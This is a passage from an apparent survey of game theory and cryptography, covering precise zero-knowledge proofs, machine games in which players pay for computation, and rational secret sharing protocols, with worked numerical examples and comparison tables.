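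One could add such moves to the finite game by letting Ann stop the mediator after she sees her own advice. Obedience is then no longer a sequential equilibrium, because she can stop the mediator when she receives Z, and the only equilibrium of the remaining game gives her a payoff of 9. The theorems carry over only equilibria that the finite game already has.

Halpern and colleagues' own replacement for a mediator fits within these limits. Ann puts a number in an envelope, Bob names a number, and when Ann opens the envelope, the sum selects a Nash equilibrium from a list. If she destroys the envelope, everyone plays the equilibrium that is worst for her. The method covers games with more than two players, as well as mixtures that Gradwohl and colleagues had to exclude because another mixture gives both players a higher payoff. But it produces only mixtures of Nash equilibria, which are always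 Nash-punishable because no equilibrium on the list gives a player less than that player's worst equilibrium.

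## Players who pay for computation

Polynomial time limits how fast running time grows with n, so a program that takes a second and one that takes a century can both run in polynomial time. The alternative is to count the steps a program actually takes. Pass took this approach to knowledge, and he and Joseph Halpern then applied it to games.

### Reproducing a record in the time it took

Pass keeps the simulator from ordinary zero knowledge and limits its running time in every single run. A proof is perfect zero knowledge with precision p if for every verifier program V\*, polynomial-time or not, there is a simulator S that meets two conditions for every true statement:

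1. S's output has exactly the same distribution as V\*'s record of a real conversation.
2. Whenever S outputs a record v, it has taken at most p(n, t) steps, where n is the length of the statement and t is the number of steps that V\* takes in v.

The precision is linear if p is a linear function of t alone. If p(n, t) = 2t, Bob could produce by himself in two hours any record that he gets from Ann in one hour. In the computational version, V\* must run in polynomial time and the records need only be computationally indistinguishable.

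To show that ordinary zero knowledge is weaker, Pass considers a verifier that takes n steps in 99 percent of conversations and n⁵⁰ steps in the rest, depending on the messages it receives. A well-known protocol by Feige and Shamir has a simulator that runs the verifier's program n² times with new messages. If n is 100, the chance that all 10,000 runs are fast is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the simulator almost always needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ steps to produce a record that the verifier usually gets in 100. The protocol is still zero knowledge because n⁵⁰ is a polynomial, but this simulator breaks the second condition.

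The simulator for the graph protocol has a milder form of the problem, because it discards about one try per round. If one graph in a hundred slows Bob's program down, then over 30 rounds there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one discarded try was slow, even if his program ran fast on every graph in the final record.

Both simulators only feed messages to Bob's program and rewind it, so they can't adapt to how long it runs. Pass proves that a simulator of this kind can achieve polynomial precision only for statements that Bob could have decided efficiently without Ann. His own simulators count the program's steps and cut it off when it runs too long. In some of his protocols, Bob first proves that he knows a secret, and the simulator has to extract that secret from Bob's program. It times the program's answer to one question, rewinds, and asks a different question, giving up if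 the second answer takes longer than the first. The second answer is no slower than the first at least half the time, so extraction almost certainly succeeds over many repetitions. The total work is about twice that of the original run. If one-way functions exist, every statement with a short, efficiently checkable proof has a zero-knowledge argument with linear precision, using slightly more than log n rounds.

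Precise zero knowledge protects facts that are feasible but laborious to compute. In Pass's example, a researcher has found a correlation in a public database after n⁵ steps and wants to prove that it exists without making other correlations easier to find. Ordinary zero knowledge doesn't guarantee this, because anyone could find them all in polynomial time. Precise zero knowledge would remain useful even if P equaled NP.

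Linear precision also makes conversations more deniable. Suppose Bob shows Carol a record of his conversation with Ann an hour after meeting her. If he would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps to invent the record, Carol has good reason to think it is real. With linear precision, he could have invented it in about the time the conversation took.

### Games with a charge for computing

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a game in which one player sees a random odd n-bit number. The player can say whether it is prime, winning $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or can decline to answer and take $1. In standard game theory, the player should always work out the answer. Limiting the player to polynomial time doesn't change this, because primality can be tested in polynomial time. But once n is so large that the test costs more than a dollar to run, a sensible player takes the dollar.

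In a machine game, each player i has private information tᵢ, called a type, and chooses a program Mᵢ that reads tᵢ, may toss coins, and outputs a move. A complexity function Cᵢ assigns a whole number to the program and what it read in that run. The number can represent running time, memory, program length, or the effort of giving up a familiar strategy. Player i's payoff uᵢ(t, a, c) depends on everyone's types t, moves a and complexities c, so it can reward a player for finishing before another. The definition of Nash equilibrium stays the same, with programs M in place of strategies and Uᵢ as player i's expected payoff.

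When players pay for computation, Nash's guarantee that an equilibrium exists no longer holds. Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar, and each pays $1 for a program that always makes the same move or $2 for one that tosses coins. Tossing coins can't win Ann more on average than her best fixed move, which costs a dollar less, so she does better by switching to that move. The same is true of Bob. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one could win by changing, so the game has no equilibrium.

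Halpern and Pass show that the problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps, including coin tosses, are free and only later steps cost money. A program that tosses at most T fair coins gives each move a probability of the form m/2ᵀ, which is never exactly one third. A player could toss two coins, assign three of the four results to the three moves, and try again on the fourth, but there is no limit on how long this might take. Playing rock if 10,000 tosses have not produced a move changes the probabilities by only about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, so the players can come very close to an equilibrium without reaching one.

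They also give conditions that guarantee an equilibrium. The game must have finitely many types and finitely many deterministic programs, and players may choose among these programs at random. Randomizing must not itself lower a player's payoff; only running the selected program may do so. A computer must be able to calculate the payoffs and the type probabilities to any accuracy. One can then treat the programs as moves in an ordinary finite game and apply Nash's theorem. The race to solve ever more puzzles isn't a counterexample, because its set of programs is infinite.

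### Cooperating because counting is expensive

Costs can also create equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D):

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
| **D** | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the players repeat the game for a known number of rounds, both should defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In experiments, people often cooperate anyway.

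A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose each program receives that move as input at the start of each round, so that tit for tat needs no memory, and that using memory lowers a player's payoff by at least α. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δᵐ, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. Halpern and Pass prove that if N > 2 and α ≥ 2δᴺ, both players using tit for tat is an equilibrium.

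If there were no charge for memory, the best response to tit for tat would be to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains 2δᴺ, but the player has to count the rounds, and the memory charge for this is at least as large as the gain. Defecting in an earlier round k gains 2δᵏ but loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹ in the next round. A program without memory could defect at random, but it couldn't wait until the last round to defect.

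With δ = 0.9 and payoffs in dollars, a charge of about one cent is enough to sustain cooperation for 50 rounds, while 10 rounds requires about 70 cents. Halpern and Pass note that the explanation is testable. If people cooperate because counting is a burden, showing them how many rounds remain should change their behavior.

Always defecting needs no memory either, and it is still the best reply to a player who always defects. The penalty for using memory therefore makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

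### When a protocol is as good as a mediator

Halpern and Pass (2010), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, connect precise simulation and machine games through a theorem about replacing mediators. They define what a protocol must do to replace a mediator in terms of incentives alone, and prove that this definition is equivalent to a form of secure computation.

Let F be a mediator that computes a function of the players' inputs. Let Λ be the strategy "send F your true input and output its reply", and let Π be a protocol that the players run without F. The incentive side needs two definitions:

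- **Robust equilibrium.** A game with complexity function C′ is at most a p-speedup of the same game with complexity function C if C′(M, v) ≤ C(M, v) ≤ p(C′(M, v)) for every program M and every record v of what it reads. An equilibrium is p-robust if it remains one in every such game. With p(c) = 2c, for example, nobody would change programs after buying a computer up to twice as fast.
- **Universal implementation.** Π universally implements F for a class of games, with error ε, if the following holds in every game of the class where using Λ is a p-robust equilibrium. Running Π is an equilibrium up to gains of ε, and for all inputs it produces the same distribution of outputs as Λ. The implementation is strong if, in addition, whenever doing nothing is a p-robust best reply to others who use Λ, it is also a best reply, up to ε, to others who run Π.

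The cryptographic side is weak precise secure computation. For every input length n, attacker A, test D and distribution of inputs, there must be an ideal-world attacker Ã such that

Pr[D(real record, 1) = 1] − Pr[D(ideal record, b) = 1] ≤ ε(n).

Here b is 1 if Ã's complexity in that run is at most p(n, c), where c is A's complexity in the record that Ã outputs, and b is 0 otherwise. The test can therefore detect a simulator that exceeds this bound. In all these definitions, a group of players who might collude counts as a single player.

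The theorem covers games in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1, players may use any program that halts, and no player prefers to compute more. For these games, if Π is a weak precise secure computation of F's function, then it is a strong universal implementation of F with the same p and ε. The converse also holds, with essentially the same error. Both directions assume that running Π honestly has the same constant complexity as using Λ. The first direction also assumes that the protocol treats a player who sends nothing as having an empty input, and the converse also assumes that copying output from one place to another adds no complexity.

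As in the theorem of Psomas and colleagues, the first direction uses the simulator to turn any profitable deviation from the protocol into one against the mediator. The new deviation must also cost nearly the same as the original in every run, which ordinary simulation doesn't guarantee. Ordinary simulation could turn a deviation that usually takes n steps into one that always takes n⁵⁰, and the extra cost could cancel the player's gain.

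For the converse, suppose Ann has an attack that no ideal-world attacker can match, and that some test D detects the difference. Halpern and Pass build a game that pays her according to D's answer, or a fixed amount if she does nothing. They set the fixed amount so that doing nothing is her best choice when there is a mediator. In the protocol, she earns more by attacking, so the protocol isn't a strong implementation. This is also why the definition protects privacy without mentioning it. If a protocol leaked Bob's input to Ann, there would be some game in which she profited from the leak and Bob would refuse to take part.

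The result applies only to protocols that must work in essentially every game. For these, assuming that people are selfish rather than malicious makes design no easier. Halpern and Pass suggest looking for simpler protocols that work in narrower classes, such as games where players can punish a cheater.

"Weak" mainly means that the simulator is chosen after the test and may depend on it, whereas Pass's simulator has to fool every test. Bob could then invent a record that fools Carol's test but be unable to invent one that fools everybody, so the game-theoretic notion doesn't guarantee deniability. Halpern and Pass leave open how to define deniability through incentives.

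### Choosing to forget

If using memory lowers a player's utility, the player may choose not to remember. The tit-for-tat player, for example, chooses not to keep track of which round it is. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) puts two histories in the same information set if they leave the player's program in the same internal state, so players determine which histories they will be able to tell apart when they choose their programs.

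As a result, a player may not want to follow the best advance plan midway. In one of their examples, a program reads an input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It earns 2 for writing nothing, 3 for writing 00 if the input is 0, and 4 for writing 11 if the input is 1. Other answers lose money. A short program that writes 11 on input 1 and nothing on input 0 is free. A longer program that writes 11 on input 1 and 00 on input 0 costs 0.75 whatever the input.

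| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short program** | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **Long program** | 2.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The short program is better in advance, but a player who has just read a 0 would rather have the long one.

Halpern and Pass therefore define two kinds of sequential equilibrium. Let (Mᵢ, q, M′ᵢ) be the program that runs Mᵢ until it reaches state q and M′ᵢ from then on, and let μ be the players' beliefs about what has happened when a program is in a given state. In an interim sequential equilibrium,

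Uᵢ(M | q, μ) ≥ Uᵢ((Mᵢ, q, M′ᵢ), M₋ᵢ | q, μ)

for every player i, every state q of Mᵢ and every M′ᵢ that makes the combined program well defined and allowed in the game. An ex ante sequential equilibrium has to satisfy this only for switches that leave the complexity unchanged in every run that doesn't reach q. Switching to the long program raises the cost on input 1 as well, so the short program is an ex ante equilibrium but not an interim one.

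The conflict comes from charging for the whole program in every run. If the player paid the 0.75 only on input 0, the long program would average 3.125 and be the better choice both in advance and midway. Halpern and Pass prove that the two notions coincide whenever a change to the program affects the cost only of runs that reach the changed part. Running time and memory use have this property, but program size generally doesn't.

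If every extra state in a program lowers a player's payoff, no equilibrium program contains a state that it never reaches, and every Nash equilibrium is an ex ante sequential equilibrium. This undermines the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, in which Bob punishes Ann if she quits. If she never quits, he raises his payoff by deleting the instructions for punishing her, and then she can safely quit. Tit for tat avoids the problem because the same instruction, "copy the last move", both rewards and punishes.

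### How much depends on the cost function

One can make any computable strategies an equilibrium by putting large enough penalties on the computation that all other strategies require. Halpern and Pass acknowledge this and reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. That supports the model as realistic but doesn't make it predictive. The penalties explain behavior convincingly only if there is evidence for them apart from that behavior, such as an experiment with a round counter.

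The results depend to different degrees on how computation is charged for. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium when tossing coins costs more than playing a fixed move, but if the difference is a hundredth of a cent, playing each move with probability one third is still nearly an equilibrium, since neither player can gain more than that by switching. Cooperation in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma needs only a small charge, but the charge must be for memory. Sequential equilibrium can depend even on how the players write down their moves. In a game from the 2019 paper, Alice can stop and give both players 1, or continue and let Bob choose between 3 each and nothing for either. If a program that does nothing counts as stopping for Alice and as choosing nothing for Bob, there is an equilibrium in which neither computes anything and both get 1. If it counts as continuing for Alice and as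 choosing 3 each for Bob, any charge for computing eliminates that outcome, because Bob's cheapest program then gives Alice 3 if she continues.

The equivalence theorem is more robust, since it holds for every complexity function that meets its conditions. But one condition is that an honest run of the protocol is no more complex than sending a message to the mediator, which is false if one counts every step. Halpern and Pass satisfy this condition by measuring coarsely, for example by counting every n² steps as one unit. The theorem therefore counts the computation players use for elaborate attacks but treats the computation needed to follow the protocol as negligible.

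Machine games also don't count the computation needed to choose a program. The model assumes players know every program's complexity and which program is best, although working this out may be harder than running the program. In the game with prime numbers, Halpern and Pass have the player choose a program before seeing the number, because the best program for any particular number simply prints the right answer. They suggest letting players start with a few programs they understand and give up some utility to discover others, but they have not worked out what an optimal decision would then be.

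## Rational secret sharing

In the salary protocol, Carol can announce a false sum after hearing the other two, so that only she knows the total. The same temptation arises whenever several people must combine their pieces of something valuable. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) studies the simplest case, in which a dealer has divided a secret among the players.

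### Dividing a secret

An m-out-of-n secret sharing scheme gives each of n people a share of a secret. Any m of them together can recover the secret, and any m − 1 learn nothing about it. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives the example of someone who hides a pot of gold and gives each heir a share of the secret location.

Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme uses the fact that two points determine a line, three a parabola, and m a polynomial of degree m − 1. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of Ann, Bob and Carol should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 11. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, to get the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, and gives Ann, Bob and Carol its values at 1, 2 and 3.

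| Player | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 |
| Bob | 7 + 10 = 17 | 6 |
| Carol | 7 + 15 = 22 | 0 |

The secret is f(0). Ann and Bob subtract their shares to find the slope, 6 − 1 = 5, then subtract the slope from Ann's share to get 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Ann learns nothing about the secret from her share alone, even with unlimited computing power, because the slope was random and every possible secret would have given her the same share with some slope. For example, a secret of 3 with a slope of 9 would also have given her a 1. For a threshold of m, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree m − 1 instead of a line.

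Protocols that use secret sharing usually assume that enough share holders are honest. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025) uses it to divide a resource without revealing people's preferences. The protocol sets the threshold at half the participants and relies on an honest majority.

### Why nobody reveals a share

Halpern and Teague drop that assumption and suppose that each player has these preferences:

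- Only who ends up learning the secret matters.
- Learning the secret is always better than not learning it.
- If a player's own result is the same either way, the player prefers that fewer others learn the secret.

Suppose the players try to recover the secret by announcing their shares simultaneously. The dealer has signed the shares, so nobody can announce a false one, but anyone can stay silent. Each player's best choice depends on how many others reveal their shares.

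- **Fewer than m − 1.** Ann won't learn the secret, and revealing her share can only help the others.
- **Exactly m − 1.** Ann learns the secret whether or not she reveals her share. If she stays silent, the players who revealed theirs don't learn it.
- **More than m − 1.** Everybody learns the secret whatever Ann does.

Staying silent is never worse for Ann and is sometimes better, so it weakly dominates revealing. With two players and a threshold of two, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player gets 10 if she alone learns the secret, 6 if both learn it, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only the other player does.

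| | Bob reveals | Bob withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann reveals** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Ann withholds** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

When more than m players take part, it is a Nash equilibrium for all of them to reveal, because no single share makes a difference. But even then Ann has no reason to reveal, and she does better to stay silent if she thinks some of the others might stay silent too. Halpern and Teague therefore require a protocol to be a Nash equilibrium that survives repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies. They delete every player's weakly dominated strategies, then those that are weakly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and so on.

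Halpern and Teague prove that no protocol with a known maximum length meets this standard. The argument is backward induction from the last round, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. The full proof is harder because silence dominates a strategy only if it does strictly better against some strategies the other players still have, so the proof has to establish almost exactly which strategies are deleted at each stage. They also note that the theorem doesn't hold for several other refinements of Nash equilibrium, including sequential equilibrium, so its significance depends on whether deletion of dominated strategies is the right test.

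It also depends on the third preference, that as few others as possible learn the secret. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* describes Halpern and Teague's model as treating the secret as a rivalrous, excludable good, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others and that people can be kept from it. A pot of gold is such a good, but the password to a family photo album is not, and heirs who held shares of the password would have little reason to withhold them.

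### Hiding which round counts

Because a known last round causes the problem, Halpern and Teague make the length of the protocol random. In their simplest version, three players hold shares with a threshold of three. Each tosses a coin and reveals a share only on heads, and afterwards they all show their coins. If someone has cheated, everyone stops permanently. Otherwise, unless all three shares were revealed, the dealer issues new shares from a new polynomial and they try again. A player who tosses heads and withholds learns the secret alone only if the other two also tossed heads, which has probability 1/4. With the payoffs above, withholding earns 3.25 on average, compared with 6 for cooperating.

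This version fails when exactly two coins land heads, because the player who tossed tails receives both of the other shares and is the only one to learn the secret. The full protocol prevents this.

1. The dealer gives each player a new signed share.
2. Each player privately tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α.
3. The players work out whether the number of heads is odd, without showing one another their coins. They do this by splitting each result into two random pieces and passing the pieces around, much as the three colleagues did with their salaries.
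4. If the number is odd, every player with heads reveals a share.
5. If all three shares appear, the players have the secret. If the number was odd and one share appeared, or it was even and none did, they start again. In any other case someone has cheated, and they stop for good.

If the number of heads is odd, either all three players have heads and everybody learns the secret, or only one does and the single share that appears is useless on its own. Suppose Ann has heads and the number is odd. The other two both have heads with probability α²/(α² + (1 − α)²), and otherwise both have tails. With a fair coin, each case has probability one half, so withholding her share earns Ann 5.5 on average, which is less than 6. With these payoffs, the protocol works for any α below about 0.53. An attempt succeeds with probability α³ and takes five rounds of messages, so with fair coins the players need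 40 rounds on average.

Larger groups split into three teams, whose leaders collect the shares and run the protocol. Gordon and Katz (2006) point out in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* that this creates a second, undesirable equilibrium in which the three leaders recover the secret and keep it to themselves. The protocol also needs private channels between the players, and the dealer has to return for every attempt.

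### Two players and fake secrets

Halpern and Teague claimed that two players with a threshold of two could not solve the problem, even with a protocol of unlimited length. The coin-tossing protocol fails for two players because if Ann reveals her share and Bob withholds his, Bob has both shares and can learn the secret.

Gordon and Katz found that the proof of this claim appears to be correct but assumes that the dealer hands out only genuine shares, which the model does not require. In their protocol, the players know the possible values of the secret, and in each round the dealer secretly chooses between two options.

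- With probability β, the dealer issues new shares of the real secret.
- With probability 1 − β, the dealer issues shares of a value that can't be the secret.

In each round, both players reveal their shares simultaneously. If they recover a possible secret, they stop. If they recover an impossible one, they go on to the next round. If one player withholds a share, the other never reveals a share again.

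In the earlier example, the secret is a digit and arithmetic wraps around at 11, so the dealer can use 10 as the fake. With a random slope of 3, Ann gets 10 + 3 = 13, which wraps to 2, and Bob gets 10 + 6 = 16, which wraps to 5. Together they recover 10 and know that the round was fake. Ann can't tell this from her share alone, because a single share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10 in both real and fake rounds.

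Let U⁺ be Ann's payoff for learning the secret alone, U her payoff if both learn it, and U⁻ her payoff if neither does. If she follows the protocol, she eventually gets U. If she withholds, she gets U⁺ if the round is real and U⁻ if it is fake, since Bob will never cooperate again. She has no reason to withhold if

U > βU⁺ + (1 − β)U⁻, or equivalently β < (U − U⁻)/(U⁺ − U⁻).

With payoffs of 10, 6 and 1, this means 6 > 10β + (1 − β), so β must be below 5/9. The same calculation applies in every round, because fake rounds reveal nothing about the secret. The expected number of rounds is 1/β, which is slightly more than 1.8 if β is just below 5/9 and 2 if β is 1/2. The protocol takes longer when learning the secret alone is worth more. If it were worth 1,000, β would have to be below 5/999, and the players would need about 200 rounds on average.

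The same protocol and bound work for any number of players and any threshold. The protocol needs no private channels between players or team leaders.

The dealer still has to take part in every round. To avoid this, Gordon and Katz have the dealer hand out one set of signed shares at the start. In each round, the players run a secure computation on these shares that replaces the dealer and returns new shares of either the real secret or a fake. If the security of this computation depends on the players being computationally bounded, proving that the protocol is stable requires a notion of equilibrium for such players, which Gordon and Katz left to later work.

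### A last round that nobody will reach

Kol and Naor (2008), in *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information*, object that such protocols do have a last round. The messages of the first secure computation contain the players' shares, protected only by the difficulty of some computation. Suppose the protection depends on a key with K possible values. Ann can follow the protocol exactly while testing one key per round on the messages from round 1. By round K, she is certain to have found the key and can work out the secret alone, so she has no further reason to cooperate. If both players know this, round K is in effect the last round, and backward induction rules out cooperation from round 1 onward.

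Ann and Bob will almost certainly never get near round K. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with β at one half, the chance that the protocol lasts even 128 rounds is about 2⁻¹²⁸. The protocol is still a computational Nash equilibrium, because that definition disregards such small chances. But backward induction depends on what a player would do if the game reached a given round, however unlikely that is. A short inductive argument covers every round, so a bounded player doesn't have to think through them one by one.

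Kol and Naor's solution ensures that rounds before the last contain no information about the secret. It uses encryption with two kinds of public key. A message encrypted with a meaningful key can be read by anyone who has the matching private key. Encryption with a meaningless key destroys the message, so even unlimited computing power can't recover it. Without the private key, no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of key.

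To do this, they adapt the scheme of Goldwasser and Micali that Ann and Bob used for Chicken. A random square y² stands for 0 and xy² stands for 1, where x is part of the public key. If x is not a square, the scheme works as before. If x is a square, random squares stand for both 0 and 1. With n = 77, for example, x = 76 is meaningful, but x = 4 is meaningless because 4y² is the square of 2y.

Each round of the protocol has four steps.

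1. The players run a secure computation that creates a pair of keys from a random seed. It publishes the public key, which is meaningful with probability β, and gives each player a piece of the seed.
2. Each player encrypts their share of the secret with the public key and broadcasts the result.
3. A second secure computation checks the encrypted messages. Its inputs are the pieces of the seed, so the shares never enter it.
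4. The players reveal their pieces of the seed simultaneously and use them to rebuild the private key. If the key is meaningful, they decrypt the shares and recover the secret. Otherwise they start again.

Ann can gain by withholding her piece in step 4 only if the key is meaningful. She can't tell beforehand whether it is, so a small enough β deters her as before. If the protocol did reach round K, she would have nothing from the earlier rounds to decrypt. Kol and Naor prove that following the protocol remains a computational equilibrium after any number of rounds, even if the players have done extra calculations in private. The equilibrium also holds against any group of fewer than m cooperating players, and the expected number of rounds is proportional to 1/β.

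### Is deletion the right test?

Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, also question the test that Halpern and Teague apply. They consider a strategy called "talk once", in which a player reveals a share in the first round and then stays silent forever. Halpern and Teague used a version of it as an example of a bad solution, yet it survives repeated deletion if the game has no last round. Deleting it would require another strategy that never does worse, but talking once is better than silence against others who reveal their shares only after seeing the player talk in the first round. Many other bad strategies survive for the same reason.

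The objection also weakens the positive results. Gordon and Katz show that their protocol survives deletion by constructing an opponent of this kind, who rewards one strategy and punishes another. Surviving deletion is therefore weak evidence that players would follow the protocol.

Kol and Naor propose strict Nash equilibrium, in which every deviation makes a player worse off, not just no better off. Cooperating is then still a player's best choice if the chance that the others deviate is small enough. Everyone talking once is not a strict equilibrium, because a player who stays silent while the others talk loses nothing.

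They show that no two-player protocol for recovering the secret can be even an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the shares come from a finite set and the dealer takes no further part after handing them out. Such a protocol must contain a recognizable point after which everybody is sure to learn the secret, and nobody would reveal anything useful at that point. Their scheme avoids this by giving the players shares of different, unpredictable lengths, so nobody can foresee which round will be the last. It uses no cryptography, so unlimited computing power doesn't help a player cheat.

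### Taking turns

All the protocols so far need simultaneous broadcast, in which each player sends a message before seeing anyone else's. On an ordinary network, Ann can wait for Bob's share before deciding whether to send hers, and if Bob also waits, neither sends anything.

*Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache) solves this by waiting until the next round to signal that a round was real, so by the time Ann knows she has the secret, Bob has it too.

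The protocol uses verifiable random functions. The owner of such a function has a secret key that determines an output for every number. The outputs look random to everyone else, but the owner can prove that each one is correct. The dealer gives Ann and Bob one function each and chooses the real round in advance, by the same kind of lottery with probability β. The dealer then gives Ann the secret masked with Bob's output for that round, and gives Bob the secret masked with Ann's output.

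In each round, Bob sends his output and then Ann sends hers. Each uses the other's output to unmask a value, which is the secret in the real round and random in every other round. A second pair of functions provides the signal that the real round has passed, one round later. For example, if the secret is 7 and round 3 is real, both compute 7 in round 3 and the signal comes in round 4.

| Round | Ann's value | Bob's value | Signal |
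|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | No |
| 4 | | | Yes: the last value was right |

If one player stops, the other takes the most recent value as the secret. When Ann sees the signal in round 4, she gains nothing by stopping, because Bob already has the 7. To learn the secret alone, she would have to stop in round 3 after getting Bob's message and before sending hers, but then the 7 looks no different to her from the earlier 2 and 5.

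Fuchsbauer and colleagues also account for the chance that a player who stops in the wrong round guesses the secret correctly. If the secret is one of ten equally likely digits, a guess has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 instead of 1. The condition becomes 6 > 10β + 1.9(1 − β), so β must be below about 0.506. With β at one half, the protocol takes three rounds on average, including one for the signal.

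They use a computational version of strict Nash equilibrium. Kol and Naor had considered strictness unsuitable for bounded players, because it requires a single best strategy, and a player can always do some pointless extra calculation without changing the result. Fuchsbauer and colleagues avoid this by treating two strategies as the same if the other player can't efficiently tell them apart from the messages. Messages sent after a player has finished don't count. With k as the security parameter, a protocol is a computational strict Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

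- It is a computational Nash equilibrium.
- For every efficient strategy that is detectably different from the protocol, there is a constant c such that the strategy earns at least 1/kᶜ less than the protocol does, for infinitely many values of k.

Their protocol meets this definition because a player has only one acceptable message at each point, and anything else counts as stopping. Players therefore can't secretly signal to one another through their choice of messages. The equilibrium also holds under "trembles", meaning that if Bob follows the protocol except for a small chance of doing something arbitrary, Ann still can't do noticeably better than by outwardly following it.

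With a threshold of m, the protocol resists groups of up to m − 1 players, and the dealer prepares a separate version for each possible number of participants. If m + 1 players instead used a version designed for m, all their points would lie on one polynomial of degree m − 1 in the real round, but almost certainly not in a fake round. Conspirators who speak last could therefore recognize the real round and stop.

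The protocol also works on networks where messages can arrive late and out of order. Halpern and Teague had conjectured that this was impossible, but their conjecture was about their own standard of equilibrium.

The scheme's main weakness is that it fails if the players can recognize the secret. If Ann can test each value as she receives it, she will spot the real one in round 3 and stop before Bob gets it. This makes the scheme unsuitable for a password that she can try out, or for the prime factors of a published number. *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* (Asharov and Lindell) showed that no protocol can avoid this problem without simultaneous messages.

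The table compares the protocols for a threshold of m. The second Kol and Naor row shows a version of their scheme with shares of different lengths, adapted for players who take turns.

| Protocol | Channel | Equilibrium | Groups it resists | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Teague | Simultaneous broadcast and private channels | Nash, survives deletion | Single players | 5/α³ |
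| Gordon and Katz | Simultaneous broadcast | Nash, survives deletion | Single players | 1/β |
| Kol and Naor, two kinds of key | Simultaneous broadcast | Computational Nash after any number of rounds | Up to m − 1 | Proportional to 1/β |
| Kol and Naor, different lengths | Ordinary broadcast | Nash, up to a tiny gain | Single players | Proportional to m/β |
| Fuchsbauer and colleagues | Ordinary network | Computational strict Nash | Up to m − 1 | Proportional to 1/β |

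Rational secret sharing is much easier when a few participants are honest. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) gives a protocol for many self-interested players and a small honest minority. The protocol takes only two rounds over an ordinary broadcast channel.

### Whether the designer must know the payoffs

Every protocol in the table uses a probability that depends on the players' payoffs. When β is one half, Gordon and Katz's protocol fails if learning the secret alone is worth more than 11. Halpern and Teague think it reasonable to expect that the designer knows enough to choose a small enough probability. Asharov and Lindell reply that people may not know their own payoffs, let alone other people's, and may gain by lying about them.

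They prove that no single two-player protocol works for every value the players might place on learning the secret alone. When the players take turns, such a protocol would have to be fair against every efficient attack, because if one let Ann learn the secret alone with even a small but noticeable probability, she would have reason to use it whenever she valued that outcome highly enough. Ann and Bob could use such a fair protocol to reveal a jointly chosen random bit, which would give them a perfectly fair coin toss, and Cleve proved that this is impossible.

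Asharov and Lindell use a different argument to show that, with simultaneous messages, the expected number of rounds must be more than 1/(8√b). Here b = (U − U⁻⁻)/(U⁺ − U⁻⁻), and U⁻⁻ is the payoff for being the only one left out. Stopping early in any round is unprofitable only if it makes a player at most about 2b more likely than the other to know the secret. The players start with almost no chance of knowing a long random secret, and this chance can rise by only about 2b per round. Adding up these chances over all the rounds gives the bound.

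If learning the secret alone is worth a million and the other payoffs are as before, any protocol needs more than 51 rounds on average. Gordon and Katz's protocol needs about 200,000. The designer needs only an upper limit on the value of learning the secret alone, not the exact payoffs, but a loose limit makes the protocol much longer.

Not knowing the payoffs matters less when there are more players. Asharov and Lindell, in *Cryptography meets Game Theory*, consider three players who all take part, although two shares are enough to recover the secret. Half the rounds are real and half are fake, and everybody stops if someone withholds a share. If Ann withholds in a real round, Bob and Carol can still recover the secret, so she gets 6, and if she withholds in a fake round, she gets 1. Her average is 3.5, compared with 6 for cooperating. The value of learning the secret alone doesn't affect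 this calculation because Ann never learns it alone.

This works because there is a spare share. If exactly m players take part, the dealer can create a spare share by masking the secret with a random string, then sharing the string with a threshold of m and the masked secret with a lower threshold. Asharov and Lindell show that, with simultaneous messages, a protocol can work for all payoffs if it only has to resist groups smaller than m/2, but no protocol can do so if it has to resist groups of m/2 or more.

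### Making the other player believe something false

In the example where Bob and Ann take turns, Ann could stop in round 2 after getting Bob's message. Bob would then mistake the 9 from round 1 for the secret. Ann wouldn't learn the secret either, so she wouldn't do this under the usual preferences, but Asharov and Lindell think that stopping could sometimes benefit her. If Bob is a competitor who will act on the false value in public, Ann may value the damage to his reputation more than the secret.

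They prove that when two players take turns, no single protocol can prevent this for every value a player might place on misleading the other. If the designer knows that value, the dealer can add rounds that one player knows to be fake and the other doesn't. If Ann stops in a round that Bob knows to be fake, he concludes that he doesn't know the secret rather than accepting a wrong one. With enough of these rounds, Ann no longer gains by trying to mislead him. Simultaneous broadcast removes the problem, because Bob can then recognize a fake value.

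### Recent work

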